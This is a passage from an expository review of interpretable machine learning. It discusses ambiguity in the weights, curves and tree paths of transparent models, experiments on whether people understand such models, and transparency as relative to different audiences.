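Lipton adds that weights depend on how developers prepare the data. For example, recording debt in thousands of euros instead of euros makes its weight a thousand times larger without changing any prediction. So unless the inputs share a common scale, the input with the largest weight may not be the most influential.

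Preparing the data can also make a model's inputs hard to interpret. Lipton points out that linear models often need heavily engineered inputs to compete with deep neural networks, which can work on nearly raw data. In his own work on medical records, linear models approached the accuracy of a neural network only with inputs that were hard to interpret. A developer may therefore have to choose between a linear model with obscure inputs and a neural network that uses familiar inputs but is itself hard to understand.

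### Curves that can be redrawn

An additive model replaces each weight of a linear model with a curve. *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability* (2022) correctly calls the graphs of these curves an exact description of how the model computes a prediction, but a different set of curves may add up to the same predictions.

Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, start with a harmless case. If a developer raises one curve by a constant $\Delta$ and lowers another by the same amount, the total doesn't change:

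$$f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) = \big(f_1(x_1) + \Delta\big) + \big(f_2(x_2) - \Delta\big)$$

Developers can settle this by requiring every curve to average zero over the data. The shapes stay the same, so readers lose nothing.

Models with terms for pairs of inputs have a more serious problem, because a pair term can include effects that could equally be assigned to the curves for single inputs. Suppose two drugs are harmless separately but add 4 points of risk when a patient takes both. The obvious description gives each drug 0 points and the combination 4. Another description gives the same totals but starts every patient at 1 point. Each drug then adds 1 point if the patient takes it and subtracts 1 if not. The pair term adds 1 point if the patient takes both drugs or neither, and subtracts 1 if the patient takes only one.

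| Drugs taken | Obvious description | Other description (start, drug A, drug B, pair) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0 |
| Only A | 0 | 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Only B | 0 | 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Both | 4 | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 |

The two descriptions give the same output for every possible patient, so they are the same function. But a doctor reading the graph for drug A would see no effect in one version and a clear increase in risk in the other.

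Zhang and colleagues describe the usual remedy, which is to extend the rule about averages to the pair terms. Each pair term must average zero over either of its inputs, so that it doesn't contain an effect that belongs to one input alone. If half of the patients take each drug, independently of the other, the rule gives the second description. If only a tenth take each drug, the contribution of taking drug A falls from 1 point to 0.36, because a patient on drug A is now less likely to be on drug B as well. The function is the same, but the curves that the rule produces have changed with the population. This matters for recent accurate additive models, which often include many pairs.

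Correlated inputs can make a model's curves ambiguous even without pair terms. If some curve of $x_1$ nearly equals some curve of $x_2$ throughout the data, developers can add the first to the model's curve for $x_1$ and subtract the second from its curve for $x_2$ with almost no loss of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues show this on artificial data for which they know the true formula. The target depends directly on three inputs, $X_1$, $X_5$ and $X_6$, but $X_5$ is nearly the square of another input, $X_3$. They trained additive models, with a small neural network for each curve, on two different sets of inputs. The typical error was 0.528 with the three correct inputs and 0.539 with $X_3$ in place of $X_5$. Results varied by about 0.01 between runs, so the error is little help in choosing between a model with a curve for $X_5$ and one with a curve for $X_3$ instead.

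Some algorithms remove the ambiguity by keeping only one of several overlapping inputs, but if two inputs are identical, the choice between them is arbitrary. Other algorithms penalise correlation between the curves, but in another of the team's tests the curves still depended on each other in non-linear ways. Zhang and colleagues would rather show experts several good models than one. They accept that one stable model may be enough for automating a decision predictably, but think relying on one is risky if the goal is to learn from the data.

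### The same accuracy with different stories

The disagreement also occurs in real data. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) trained additive models with several algorithms on ten datasets, including records of 6,172 defendants from Florida. The four best algorithms' average AUCs across the datasets differed by less than 0.2 percentage points.

Three of the models for the Florida defendants were about equally accurate but disagreed about the effects of race and time in custody. Their AUCs were between 74.2% and 74.5%, a difference much smaller than the variation between repeated runs. One model had an almost flat graph for race, which suggests no racial bias in the data, while another, built from smooth curves, showed a strong effect of race. Risk rose steeply with the length of a defendant's stay in custody in the smooth model, but the length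 of stay made no difference in a third model.

The greedy algorithm behind the flat graph for race improves, at each step, the curve that reduces the error most, so its model relies mostly on a few strong inputs. A related algorithm improves the curve for each input in turn, and it produced a visible effect of race from the same data with nearly the same accuracy. Chang and colleagues suspect that the greedy model hides racial patterns in other inputs that correlate with race, as a postcode might. They have no easy way to decide which model is closer to the causes of reoffending, but they recommend the one with more visible effects to anyone looking for bias, because people can investigate the effects they see.

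That advice conflicts with the usual preference for short models. Rudin's penalty for size favours models that leave out weak inputs, and a reader who sees no race input may conclude that race has no influence. The greedy model also made larger errors for some minorities. Its loss, a measure of error, was 6.5% higher for Asian defendants and 0.5% higher overall. This is weak evidence because there were only 31 Asian defendants, but the same thing happened in income data with larger groups, where the greedy model's loss was 19% higher for the 271 people in the racial category "other" and 5% higher overall.

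Chang and colleagues also generated artificial outcomes from known curves to check how well each algorithm recovered them. Algorithms did best when the true curve had the kind of shape they tend to produce. A method that fits smooth curves missed sudden jumps, and methods built from small trees produced jumps where the true curve was smooth. The graph of an additive model therefore reflects both a pattern in the data and the algorithm's tendency to produce certain shapes, and readers can't separate the two by looking at it.

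Even a graph that follows the data closely can be hard to interpret. In models of deaths in intensive care, the predicted risk dropped sharply when a measure of lung function was exactly 332. This happened because doctors often didn't take the measurement in healthier patients, and whoever prepared the data had filled the gaps with the average, 332. The risk also dipped when systolic blood pressure passed 175, 200 and 225, probably because doctors treat patients more aggressively above these thresholds. Like the asthma term, these dips can alert an expert to something important, but somebody without that expertise might take them for facts about the body.

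Correlated inputs also complicate the removal of the asthma term from the pneumonia model. If another input, such as a related diagnosis, carried part of the same pattern, deleting the term would leave that part in the model. *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2025) reports that suppressors affect curves as much as they affect weights, and extends the covariance correction to additive models. The extended method also works from the data.

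### Paths with unnecessary steps

Decision trees seem safer because nobody has to interpret a weight or a curve. The reader explains a decision by listing the answers on the path from the first question to the leaf. Consider a tree that outputs 1 if $x_1$ or $x_2$ is 1, and 0 otherwise. It first tests $x_1$ and outputs 1 if $x_1 = 1$. If $x_1 = 0$, it tests $x_2$ and outputs its value.

For the input $x_1 = 0$, $x_2 = 1$, the path contains both values, but $x_2 = 1$ guarantees an output of 1 whatever $x_1$ is. Logicians call a set of values that guarantees the output a sufficient reason, and they usually want one from which no value can be removed without losing the guarantee. Here $x_2 = 1$ is a sufficient reason on its own, and $x_1 = 0$ is on the path only because the tree tests $x_1$ first. If the tree tested $x_2$ first, the input $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$ would have the same problem.

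The problem grows with the number of inputs. One example is the function that outputs 1 if at least one of $n$ inputs is 1. When all inputs are 0, any tree for this function has to check every one of them, whichever order it checks them in, because a single unchecked input could change the answer. If the last input it checks is 1 instead, the path still contains $n$ values, $n - 1$ of which are zeros that play no part in the reason for the output. With 20 inputs, the reader gets a list of 20 values when one would be enough.

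Yacine Izza, Alexey Ignatiev and Joao Marques-Silva study this redundancy in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022). They prove that it can be arbitrarily large and that only a very restricted class of functions can be represented by trees without any. They found it throughout their experiments, in trees from different learning algorithms and in many trees that other authors had published. In an earlier paper, *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020), they had found redundant paths in most of the trees they trained on public datasets.

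The invented lender's scorecard has the same fault when written as a tree that checks the missed payment, the debt and the age of the account, in that order. Suppose an applicant has missed a payment, has low debt and has a young account. She scores 3 + 1 = 4 points, and the lender refuses her. Her path through the tree includes all three checks, so a letter based on it would list her low debt among the reasons for the refusal, even though the missed payment and the young account are enough for a refusal whatever her debt.

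A set of values is a sufficient reason if it contradicts every path that leads to a different outcome. The lender's tree has two paths to approval. One requires no missed payments, and she has missed one. The other requires an account at least two years old, and hers is newer. These two facts rule out both paths, so her debt can be left out of the reason. To shorten a longer path, one can delete its values one at a time, keeping each deletion if the remaining values still pass this test.

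A path can also leave out something the applicant needs to know. Another applicant has a missed payment, high debt and a young account. The tree refuses him after testing only the first two. Together they are a sufficient reason for refusal, and neither is superfluous, but the missed payment and the young account are also a sufficient reason. If he pays off his debt and applies again the next day, the lender will still refuse him. He could have seen this from the column of points, since paying off the debt would lower his total only from 6 to 4, which is still enough for refusal.

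Rule lists have similar gaps. In Rudin's list for Florida, one rule covers young men and the other two require at least two prior offences. No rule applies to a woman of 30 with one prior offence, so the list predicts no arrest, and the only reason stated is "otherwise". A reader can work out two reasons that the list leaves out. Her sex and single offence are enough for this prediction at any age, and her age and single offence would be enough for a man too.

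In *No Silver Bullet* (2023), Marques-Silva and Ignatiev conclude that even interpretable models must be explained. For them, interpretability is tied to being able to answer why a model made one prediction and not another, without including anything unnecessary. An answer read directly from a decision tree or decision list can contain any amount of unnecessary information. They therefore argue that the explanation should come from a separate, logically exact calculation, which is fast to compute for a single tree.

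This contradicts the idea that a transparent model needs no separate explanation, but it is a weaker objection to Rudin's argument about faithfulness. A redundant path is still true, since anyone with the same values on it gets the same outcome. The calculation that shortens it works on the tree itself, so it avoids the errors of a surrogate. For very small trees, people can do this calculation in their heads. Whether the shortest reason is the best one also depends on the purpose of the explanation. An engineer tracing how the program reached a leaf wants every question in order, while an applicant asking why the lender refused her doesn't want to be told about her low debt, because it didn't contribute to the refusal.

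### Understanding a model and understanding with a model

Räz replies to some of these doubts by distinguishing understanding of a model from understanding with a model. The first means grasping the model's function, and the second means using the model to learn about the part of the world that the data came from. Räz agrees with Lipton that weights are sensitive to the choice of inputs, and calls this a real problem. But he says it concerns the relation between the model and the world, which he deliberately sets aside. Trees can also change a great deal after a small change in the training data, and he treats this instability in the same way.

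The distinction explains the suppressor example. A person who reads $x_1 - x_2$ understands the function completely and can predict its output for any two numbers. The mistake is to then conclude that $x_2$ carries information about $z$. The vaccination weights are similar. Both models are clear as functions, and the mistake is to read one of them as a description of the vaccine's effect.

But people often want transparent models so that they can take this further step. The doctors in the pneumonia project wanted to compare the model with what they knew about asthma, and an auditor wants to know whether a weight on sex reflects discrimination. If transparency covers only the function, it doesn't guarantee success at either task. Räz answers that understanding what a model does is necessary, though not sufficient, for understanding why it does it. He adds that people affected by a prediction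 must know what the prediction is before they can challenge it.

For additive models, the reply addresses only part of the problem. The Florida models that disagree about race are different functions. Each is readable, and it is an open question which describes the defendants better. The same is true of the artificial models that use $X_3$ or $X_5$. They give similar outputs on the data only because the two inputs are correlated, and their outputs would differ if someone entered an unusual combination. But the two descriptions of the drug model compute the same function, so their disagreement can't be about the world. To interpret the plots, a reader has to know which rule the developer used to split the function into parts.

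Redundant paths are entirely a problem of understanding the model. Whether $x_2 = 1$ is sufficient for an output of 1 depends only on the function, so better data or knowledge of causes would not help. Räz doesn't discuss the problem, but his account of trees, in which the reader begins with the map of all the regions, suggests a way to deal with it. A reader with that map can see that the lender refuses an applicant with a missed payment and a young account whatever the answer to the debt question. People usually explain a tree's decision by giving only the path to one leaf, which doesn't show this.

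## Do people understand transparent models better when tested?

People who can do a model's arithmetic can still misread a weight or a curve. Many people may not be able to do the arithmetic, and those who can may not make better decisions after seeing the model. Five teams published experiments on this between 2018 and 2022, mostly with paid participants recruited online. Seeing a very simple model helped people predict its output, but it barely improved how well they used its advice. In three experiments, it made them worse at correcting the model's mistakes.

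### Pricing apartments with a visible formula

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran the largest of these projects. In four experiments, 3,800 laypeople estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for, with a linear model to help them. The shorter version of the model had two inputs:

$$\text{price in dollars} = 350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + 1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - 260{,}000$$

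The longer version had eight inputs, including the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Some participants saw the formula with its weights, while others saw only the inputs and the predicted price. The two versions gave the same rounded price for all but one of the apartments, so differences between the groups had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants. After practising on ten apartments, they went through twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the selling price themselves. One group worked without any model.

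People who saw the two-input formula were best at guessing the model's prediction. In a pilot for a later experiment, people with this formula made first estimates that were already close to the model's, probably because they had learned how much it adds for a bathroom. People who saw the eight-input formula guessed worse than every other group, including those who saw no formula. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, but the second experiment gave the same result. The eight-input formula has nine numbers, more than the seven or so things Rudin thinks people can keep in mind at once.

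The estimates of people who saw the two-input formula were just as far from the model's predictions as the estimates of people who had the eight-input model as a black box. People who saw the formula reported slightly more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Following it more closely would have helped them, because its average error on ordinary apartments was smaller than theirs.

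The last two apartments tested whether people would notice a bad prediction. One had a single bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, so the formula gives 1,050,000 + 726,000 − 260,000 = $1,516,000. That is far too much for a one-bedroom apartment, but the formula has no term for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. Everyone who had a model priced this apartment higher than people without one, and those who could see the formula stayed closest to its prediction. The researchers had invented this apartment, so it had no true price. The other was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms that had sold for $649,000. The two-input model predicted $1.19 million. People without a model came closest to the true price, and people who saw a formula did worse than people with a black box.

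A second experiment, with 750 people and all prices divided by ten, gave nearly the same results. In the third, 1,000 people first priced all twelve apartments without knowing that a model would follow, and then revised their estimates after seeing its predictions. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the model:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}|}{|\text{model's prediction} - \text{first estimate}|}$$

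A value of 0 means the person ignored the model, and 1 means they adopted its price. Again, there was no significant difference between the visible two-input formula and the hidden eight-input one. But this time, seeing a formula did no harm on the odd apartments.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected information overload: that people shown many numbers overlook other things on the screen, such as an odd mix of rooms, and that people who have already priced the apartment themselves are more likely to have noticed it. To test this, they showed some of the 800 participants in the fourth experiment a message in red saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among participants who didn't get the message, those who saw the formula were again less likely to correct the bad price. Those who saw both the formula and the message did about as well as people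 with a black box.

The warning clearly helped, but the problem it fixed may not have been overload, since the fourth experiment used only the two-input formula, which has three numbers. The formula may instead have reassured people. Someone who has checked that three bathrooms come to $1,050,000 may feel that they have checked the price. A warning would help with either problem, so the experiment can't separate them. It does make a third explanation less likely. In the first two experiments, people who saw the short formula had just written down an accurate guess of the model's inflated prediction, and that number may have pulled their own estimate upwards. The fourth experiment left out the guessing step, and the harm remained.

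The researchers therefore suggest that designers could ask users for their own estimate first, hide the formula until someone asks for it, and add a second model that flags unusual cases.

### Working out the output by hand

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) tested simulatability, the first of Lipton's senses of transparency, in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*. They had in mind someone like a defence lawyer, who may want to check a client's risk score and see how a small change in the facts would affect it.

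The 1,000 participants each received three models: a decision tree, a logistic regression and a very small neural network. The tree came as a diagram. The other two came as worksheets with a blank for each multiplication and each sum, so nobody needed more than school arithmetic. Participants first worked out whether the model's answer was yes or no for a given input. Then one input changed slightly and they had to give the new answer without blanks. The table shows the results for the 930 people who solved a simple addition and said they had really tried.

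| | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct first answer | 77% | 64% | 60% |
| Correct answer after the change | 77% | 62% | 54% |
| Both correct | 64% | 46% | 36% |

The order is what most researchers would expect, but the scores are low. Guessing would give 50% in the first two rows and 25% in the third. If a share $k$ of people worked out the answer and the rest tossed a coin, the share of correct answers would be $k + (1-k)/2$. On that rough assumption, the tree's score of 77% means only about 54% of people worked out its answer. The figure is about 27% for logistic regression, a standard member of the transparent class, and about 20% for the network. The difference between the regression and the network on the first task was not statistically significant.

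These models were tiny, with two to five inputs. The inputs had names like $a$ and $b$, so people couldn't use their knowledge of the subject. The study therefore measured simulatability with almost no decomposability, and people might do better with inputs they recognise.

Slack and colleagues also asked whether the number of operations in a calculation predicts how hard it is for people. In a tree, each question takes three operations and the final leaf takes two, so a path with $d$ questions takes $3d + 2$, or 17 for a path of five questions. Accuracy clearly fell as the number of operations rose for trees, but there was no clear trend for regressions or neural networks, perhaps because those examples varied less in length. Time rose with the number of operations for all three, and some people spent more than half an hour on a neural network. Nobody could reliably handle the largest networks,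 which took more than 100 operations, but the study included no trees or regressions of that length, so the difficulty may have come from either the length of the calculation or the type of model.

### What slows readers down

Counting operations treats every step as equally hard. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, varied different kinds of complexity separately. They wrote if-then rules about aliens so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. One version recommended food based on the weather and the alien's mood, and another recommended medicine based on its symptoms. Participants had to work out a recommendation, check a given one, or say whether changing one fact would affect whether it was correct.

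People slowed down most when the researchers introduced new concepts by giving a combination of conditions its own name and using that name in later rules. Each additional concept added about 6 seconds to the time people took to answer correctly. Each additional line of rules added about 1 second and each additional item in a rule's output added about 2, though these effects were significant in only one of the two versions. Repeating the same condition in several rules had no significant effect.

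People also read a combination of conditions faster when it was written out in full than when they had to look up its name, by 8 seconds in the food version and 13 in the medical one. Defining a term once and reusing it made the rules shorter but slower to use. Developers usually penalise a model for its number of leaves or terms. If the goal is to reduce reading time, these results suggest that one new concept should carry the same penalty as five or six extra lines.

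None of these kinds of complexity had a significant effect on accuracy. That seems to contradict the results for trees, but the two studies kept very different participants. Lage's team recruited 900 people and analysed only 367; almost all of the others had failed the practice questions. The researchers think, plausibly, that many of them were rushing to get paid, but some may have found the rules too hard. The remaining participants had already shown that they could use such rules and were told to put accuracy before speed, so difficulty could show up only as extra time.

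The type of question also mattered. People took 9 to 21 seconds longer to say whether a changed fact would make a difference than to work out a recommendation, and they were wrong more often. An applicant who wants to know whether paying off a debt would get her the loan is asking this harder type of question.

### Naming the most important input

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, tested 168 people who work in American schools on models that predict which students will fail, and 168 people who work in the property business on models that predict which houses will sell for at least $645,000. Each person saw one readable model, either a tree diagram or a linear formula, and one black box, a random forest, which combines the predictions of many trees. Some of the forests came with a SHAP chart. Participants had to predict the model's output for one student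 or house and name the input that had the most influence on the model's predictions overall.

On average, the readable models had no significant advantage on either task. People predicted the output best with a black box, without SHAP in the school version and with it in the housing version. They identified the most important input well with the linear formula and with the forest that had a SHAP chart, and worst with the tree.

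People who saw a tree tended to choose the input at its root, the first question, or one from the very end of a path. The root is not always the most important input, though it is a natural choice because it is at the top of the diagram and every case passes through it. Suppose a lender's tree first asks whether the applicant lives in a city. It then approves city applicants if their debt is below 40% of income, and everyone else if their debt is below 42%. Where people live affects the decision only for those with debt between 40% and 42%, while debt affects it for everybody. Even in a tree grown by a greedy algorithm, where the root is the best single question to start with, another input can contribute more in total because it appears in many later questions.

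The diagram in such a case is correct. In *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, Sokol and Vogt (2023) use the root mistake to argue that a transparent structure becomes an explanation only once someone has interpreted it correctly. That requires knowledge of both the technique and the subject. Like Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, they would let an algorithm do some of the interpreting.

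The study is weaker evidence for black boxes than its headline result suggests. Everyone, including the people with a bare random forest, received an overview showing how important each input was to the model, so the black-box group could find the answer to the second task there. The tree group had the same overview and a diagram that suggested a different answer. The study therefore compared a summary alone with a summary plus more material, and the extra material did not help on average. Bell and colleagues also concede that the second task confused people, because it showed them a particular student or house and then asked about the model as a whole. Each person answered only one question of each kind per model, so the study could have missed a real difference of moderate size.

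Bell's team also suspects information overload. In about a third of the ratings, people found the system confusing. In the school version, confused participants were much worse at predicting the output, except with the plain black box, while those who weren't confused did best and seemed to benefit from extra information. But these groups were small, with only 14 confused people who had the plain black box. Doing badly could also have led people to report confusion, since those who can't work out an answer will probably say they are confused.

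### Looking for faults in the data

Laypeople might not be the right people to test, since it took an expert to see that the asthma term in the pneumonia model was dangerous. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested whether data scientists find such faults. Their team included Rich Caruana, who had led the later work on the pneumonia model.

Researchers took census data on income and planted typical errors in it. For 10% of the high earners, for instance, they replaced the person's age with 38, the average, as if missing values had been filled in carelessly. The plot for age then had a spike at 38. They also split one type of employer into three categories named "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt". Eleven data scientists from a large technology company explored the data, some with the plots of an additive model and some with SHAP charts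 of a black box built from many trees. The two models were about equally accurate.

On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems the researchers had prepared. Four of the eleven questioned the spike at 38, and one noticed the duplicate employers. Participants were still confident, rating their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One who used the additive model wrote of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Several trusted the tools because they were publicly available and popular.

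A survey of 197 people with experience in machine learning compared the two displays. People who saw the additive model's plots answered more questions about them correctly, felt more confident in their understanding and found the work less demanding than people who saw SHAP charts. This is the clearest advantage any of the five teams found for a transparent model over an explained black box. It may partly reflect the design of the charts, because the two tools draw them differently.

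Participants could read the plots correctly without understanding them. In the plots for single inputs, one axis shows how much each value adds to the prediction. Only 1.9% of participants could accurately explain this axis, and nearly half had no idea what it meant or got it wrong. Yet about two thirds rated the model as ready for use.

For some participants, the researchers also shuffled the names of the inputs, so that the least important ones appeared to matter most. These participants had less confidence in the model, and those using the additive model ended up more sceptical than those using SHAP. But participants who saw the shuffled names were no less willing to deploy the model and no more likely to write down a suspicion about it.

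People with more experience in machine learning read the charts more accurately and were more sceptical of the model. The link with scepticism was weak, with a correlation of −0.27 between experience and the belief that the model was reasonable. Some participants differed greatly from this pattern. One with two months' experience worried about the spike in age, while another with four years' saw nothing wrong with the shuffled charts.

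### Explanations that feel right

The data scientists' confidence did not reliably reflect what they had understood, which is a problem for studies that evaluate explanations by asking people how they feel about them. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of explaining why a computer had classified an online review as fake. One highlighted the words that had contributed most to the classification, and the other was a short text written by a large language model.

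The classifier was a neural network, not an inherently transparent model. The highlighting came from layer-wise relevance propagation, a post-hoc method that works backwards through the network and divides the credit for its output among the input words. The study therefore provides little evidence about how well people read simple models, but it does show what they like in an explanation. In interviews, ten people had said they judge reviews by looking for details of a real experience, a coherent story, believable emotions and a sign of why the person wrote the review. The researchers then instructed the language model to refer to such cues. When 166 people rated both kinds of explanation, they found the texts more understandable, satisfying, trustworthy, persuasive and useful for decisions.

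A text built from cues people already believe in will sound sensible whether or not the classifier relied on them, so high ratings for persuasiveness could be a warning sign. The highlighted words have a different problem, since genuine and fake reviews use much the same vocabulary. If a classifier relies on small statistical differences between the reviews, a faithful explanation will look arbitrary to shoppers. A readable scorecard that gave points for the same words would look just as arbitrary. Naveed and colleagues don't claim that their texts are better in general.

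### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different abilities. In the apartment experiments, the same two-input formula made people better at predicting the model's output and worse at correcting it. People need only the formula to predict the output, but to correct it they have to notice something about the apartment that the formula leaves out, and attention to the formula can make that harder. Following good advice is a third ability, which depends on knowing whether the model is usually more accurate than they are. A list of weights doesn't show this, so participants could learn it only by comparing predictions with real prices during practice.

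The studies also differed in what they compared transparent models with. The hidden apartment model showed people only the inputs and a price, while Bell's random forests came with a summary of what mattered. Slack's participants could see every weight in the neural networks. Most discussions count a neural network as a black box, but in that experiment it was as open as the regression and only somewhat harder to use.

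Finally, the participants had little practice and little at stake. Bell's participants spent about nine or ten minutes on the survey questions, and the teachers among them had no real student to worry about. A refused applicant has a much stronger reason to check every point on a scorecard. None of the five teams followed people who had used one model for months, whereas a doctor may use the same scorecard for years and learn which patients it suits badly. Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that longer studies might find different behaviour, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues say the same about studies of specialists and of other models, such as trees and rule lists.

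The researchers who designed the apartment experiments clearly benefited from a visible formula. They needed an apartment that the model would price badly. They could see from the weights that each bathroom added $350,000 whatever the rest of the apartment was like, so they invented a one-bedroom home with three bathrooms. They write that such detailed analysis would have been harder with a black box. Unlike their participants, they understood linear models, had plenty of time and were looking for a fault.

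## Transparent to whom?

In the apartment experiments, the researchers could see from the two-input formula where the model would fail, but seeing the formula often made participants worse at correcting the failure. This makes it hard to call the formula transparent or opaque without specifying to whom. Several philosophers and computer scientists have concluded that transparency is a relation between a model and a receiver, the person or group meant to understand it, and that it depends on the receiver's knowledge, skills and time. On this view, a model can be transparent to its developers but opaque to the people whose applications it scores.

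### Opacity relative to a person and a time

The idea comes from the philosophy of computer simulation, where scientists rely on calculations that no human could check step by step. Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, called a process epistemically opaque relative to a person $X$ at a time $t$ if $X$ does not know, at $t$, all of its epistemically relevant elements. These are roughly the steps that matter for justifying the result. If $R$ is the set of relevant elements and $K_X(t)$ is everything $X$ knows at time $t$, then

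$$\text{the process is opaque to } X \text{ at } t \iff R \not\subseteq K_X(t)$$

Under this definition, opacity is always relative to a person and what they know. The same process can be opaque to one person but not to another, and it can stop being opaque to someone who learns more about it. A single unknown relevant element makes a process opaque, so the verdict depends heavily on which elements count as relevant. Humphreys says relevance varies with the kind of process, and his example of a mathematical proof suggests that it also varies with the reader, because one mathematician may see a step as part of the justification while another finds it too trivial to write down.

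*Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) applies the definition to machine learning. Zednik counts an element as relevant to somebody if they can cite it to explain the output or another element. An engineer might cite the value of a parameter, and a customer might cite their income. Zednik considers both kinds of explanation legitimate, but an explanation in terms of parameters is useless to most customers.

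Humphreys also defines a stronger kind of opacity. A process is essentially opaque to a person if, given that person's nature, they could never know all of its relevant elements. Zednik reads "could never" practically, so limits of time, money and computing power count. In this sense, a neural network with a billion parameters is essentially opaque to every human, which is probably why people call it a black box without saying to whom. The features a network uses can be another obstacle. According to *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), Alvarado and Humphreys argued that such systems can represent the world through features that match no familiar concept, and that people may never come to know some of these features.

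Fleisher, who defended surrogates as useful idealisations, considers a model transparent to a stakeholder if and only if that stakeholder can understand it to a sufficient degree. The stakeholders are the developers, the organisations that use the model and, most importantly, the people affected by its decisions. This standard is more forgiving than one that requires complete knowledge, because people can understand something well without knowing every detail. It also concerns what people can understand, whether or not they have tried. If a lender publishes its scorecard and an applicant hasn't looked at it yet, the card is opaque to her by Humphreys's definition but may be transparent to her by Fleisher's. Fleisher's definition is closer to how people normally use the word, though it doesn't specify how much understanding is sufficient.

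*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a 2019 survey of about 400 papers by Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, begins its definition of explainability with the words "Given a certain audience". Barredo Arrieta and colleagues argue that the audience determines both which details will help and whether those details have made anything clear. Yet the survey defines a transparent model as one that is understandable "by itself", which suggests that transparent models need no audience. A model may need no separate explanation, but someone still has to understand it. The survey also says that understandability depends on the human as well as the model, so a definition of transparency based on understandability has to depend on both.

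### One scorecard, three readers

*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett et al., 2018) distinguishes six roles people can have around a machine-learning system. One of its examples is a loan application.

| Role | Connection with the system | In a loan application |
|---|---|---|
| Creator | Owns or builds it | The lender or a software company, and their developers |
| Operator | Enters the inputs and receives the outputs | Staff who deal with customers |
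| Executor | Makes the decision that the output informs | Senior staff who set the lending policy |
| Decision subject | Lives with the decision | The applicant |
| Data subject | Supplied personal data for the training | Past borrowers |
| Examiner | Audits or investigates it | The financial regulator or ombudsman |

One person can have several roles. Somebody who plans a drive with a phone app is operator, executor and decision subject at once. It can also be unclear who has which role. Tomsett and colleagues disagreed among themselves about whether the executor of a medical decision is the doctor who recommends a treatment or the patient who accepts it.

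A clerk, an applicant and a developer would each need to know different things to understand the invented lender's scorecard, which assigns 3 points for a missed payment, 2 for high debt and 1 for a young account.

The clerk, an operator, needs to know what the words on the card mean, such as whether a payment that arrived three days late counts as missed, whether debt includes a mortgage, and whether income is measured before or after tax. In a similar example from Zednik, a bank teller enters a date of birth with the day first when the system expects the year first, and the output is meaningless. With the right definitions, the clerk can score any customer correctly without knowing why a missed payment counts for 3 points.

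Suppose the applicant with 5 points, for a missed payment and debt at 45% of income, earns €40,000 a year and owes €18,000. To understand the refusal, she needs to know her own figures, the threshold of 4 points and how percentages work. The 40% limit is €16,000 for her, so she would have to repay €2,000 to get below the threshold. That figure is the most useful thing she could learn, but it isn't on the card, so someone who is unsure about percentages could read every word and still not know what to do.

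A developer can do these sums easily, but to improve the card she also needs to know how often past borrowers with each combination of answers failed to repay, and how her predecessor got from those records to 3, 2 and 1 points. If she inherits only the card, she will know exactly what it does but have no basis for changing the points.

Some receivers need to know more about the world than about the model. Zednik points out that a senior employee who gets a risk value of 0.794 mainly needs to know that this means a fairly high risk of losing money. An examiner has to find out whether the system has learned to associate a foreign place of birth with risk. Past borrowers may want to know what would happen if they had their records deleted. Tomsett and colleagues note that a trained neural network would stay the same until somebody retrained it, and a finished scorecard would too. A nearest-neighbour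 method, which compares each applicant with stored cases, would change immediately.

Roles are only a rough guide to what people know. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) objects that a category such as "model consumers" can include both doctors and patients, who know very different things about medicine. Categories also tend to stay fixed, while people's needs change as they get used to a model. The paper therefore describes what people know separately from what they want. Knowledge can be formal, as in a textbook; instrumental, from using tools; or personal, from experience. It can concern machine learning, the field the data comes from or the wider social setting.

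The applicant may know that her payment failed because the bank mistyped her account number. Under these distinctions, that is personal knowledge about the subject of the data, and it lets her find a fault that the developer would never see in the card. A ranking from novice to expert would leave out this kind of knowledge. Suresh and colleagues used their scheme to classify the people described in 58 papers. This shows that the scheme is flexible enough for the literature, but not that it predicts who will understand a given model. Two applicants with the same role and the same score can still differ in how much of the card they understand.

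### A large tree with nothing hidden

Sokol and Vogt express their view that a transparent structure still needs interpreting in a formula from earlier work by Sokol and Flach:

$$\text{Explainability} = \text{Reasoning}\,(\text{Transparency} \mid \text{Context})$$

The vertical bar means "given", and the formula is a summary, not meant for calculation. Transparency here means only what people can inspect in the model. The context includes the situation in which people use the model and the audience's background knowledge. Reasoning is the work needed to understand the model from what is visible, and either a person or an algorithm can do it. Some of this work is procedural, such as adding up the points on a scorecard, and some is creative and needs outside knowledge, such as recognising the danger in the pneumonia model's asthma term.

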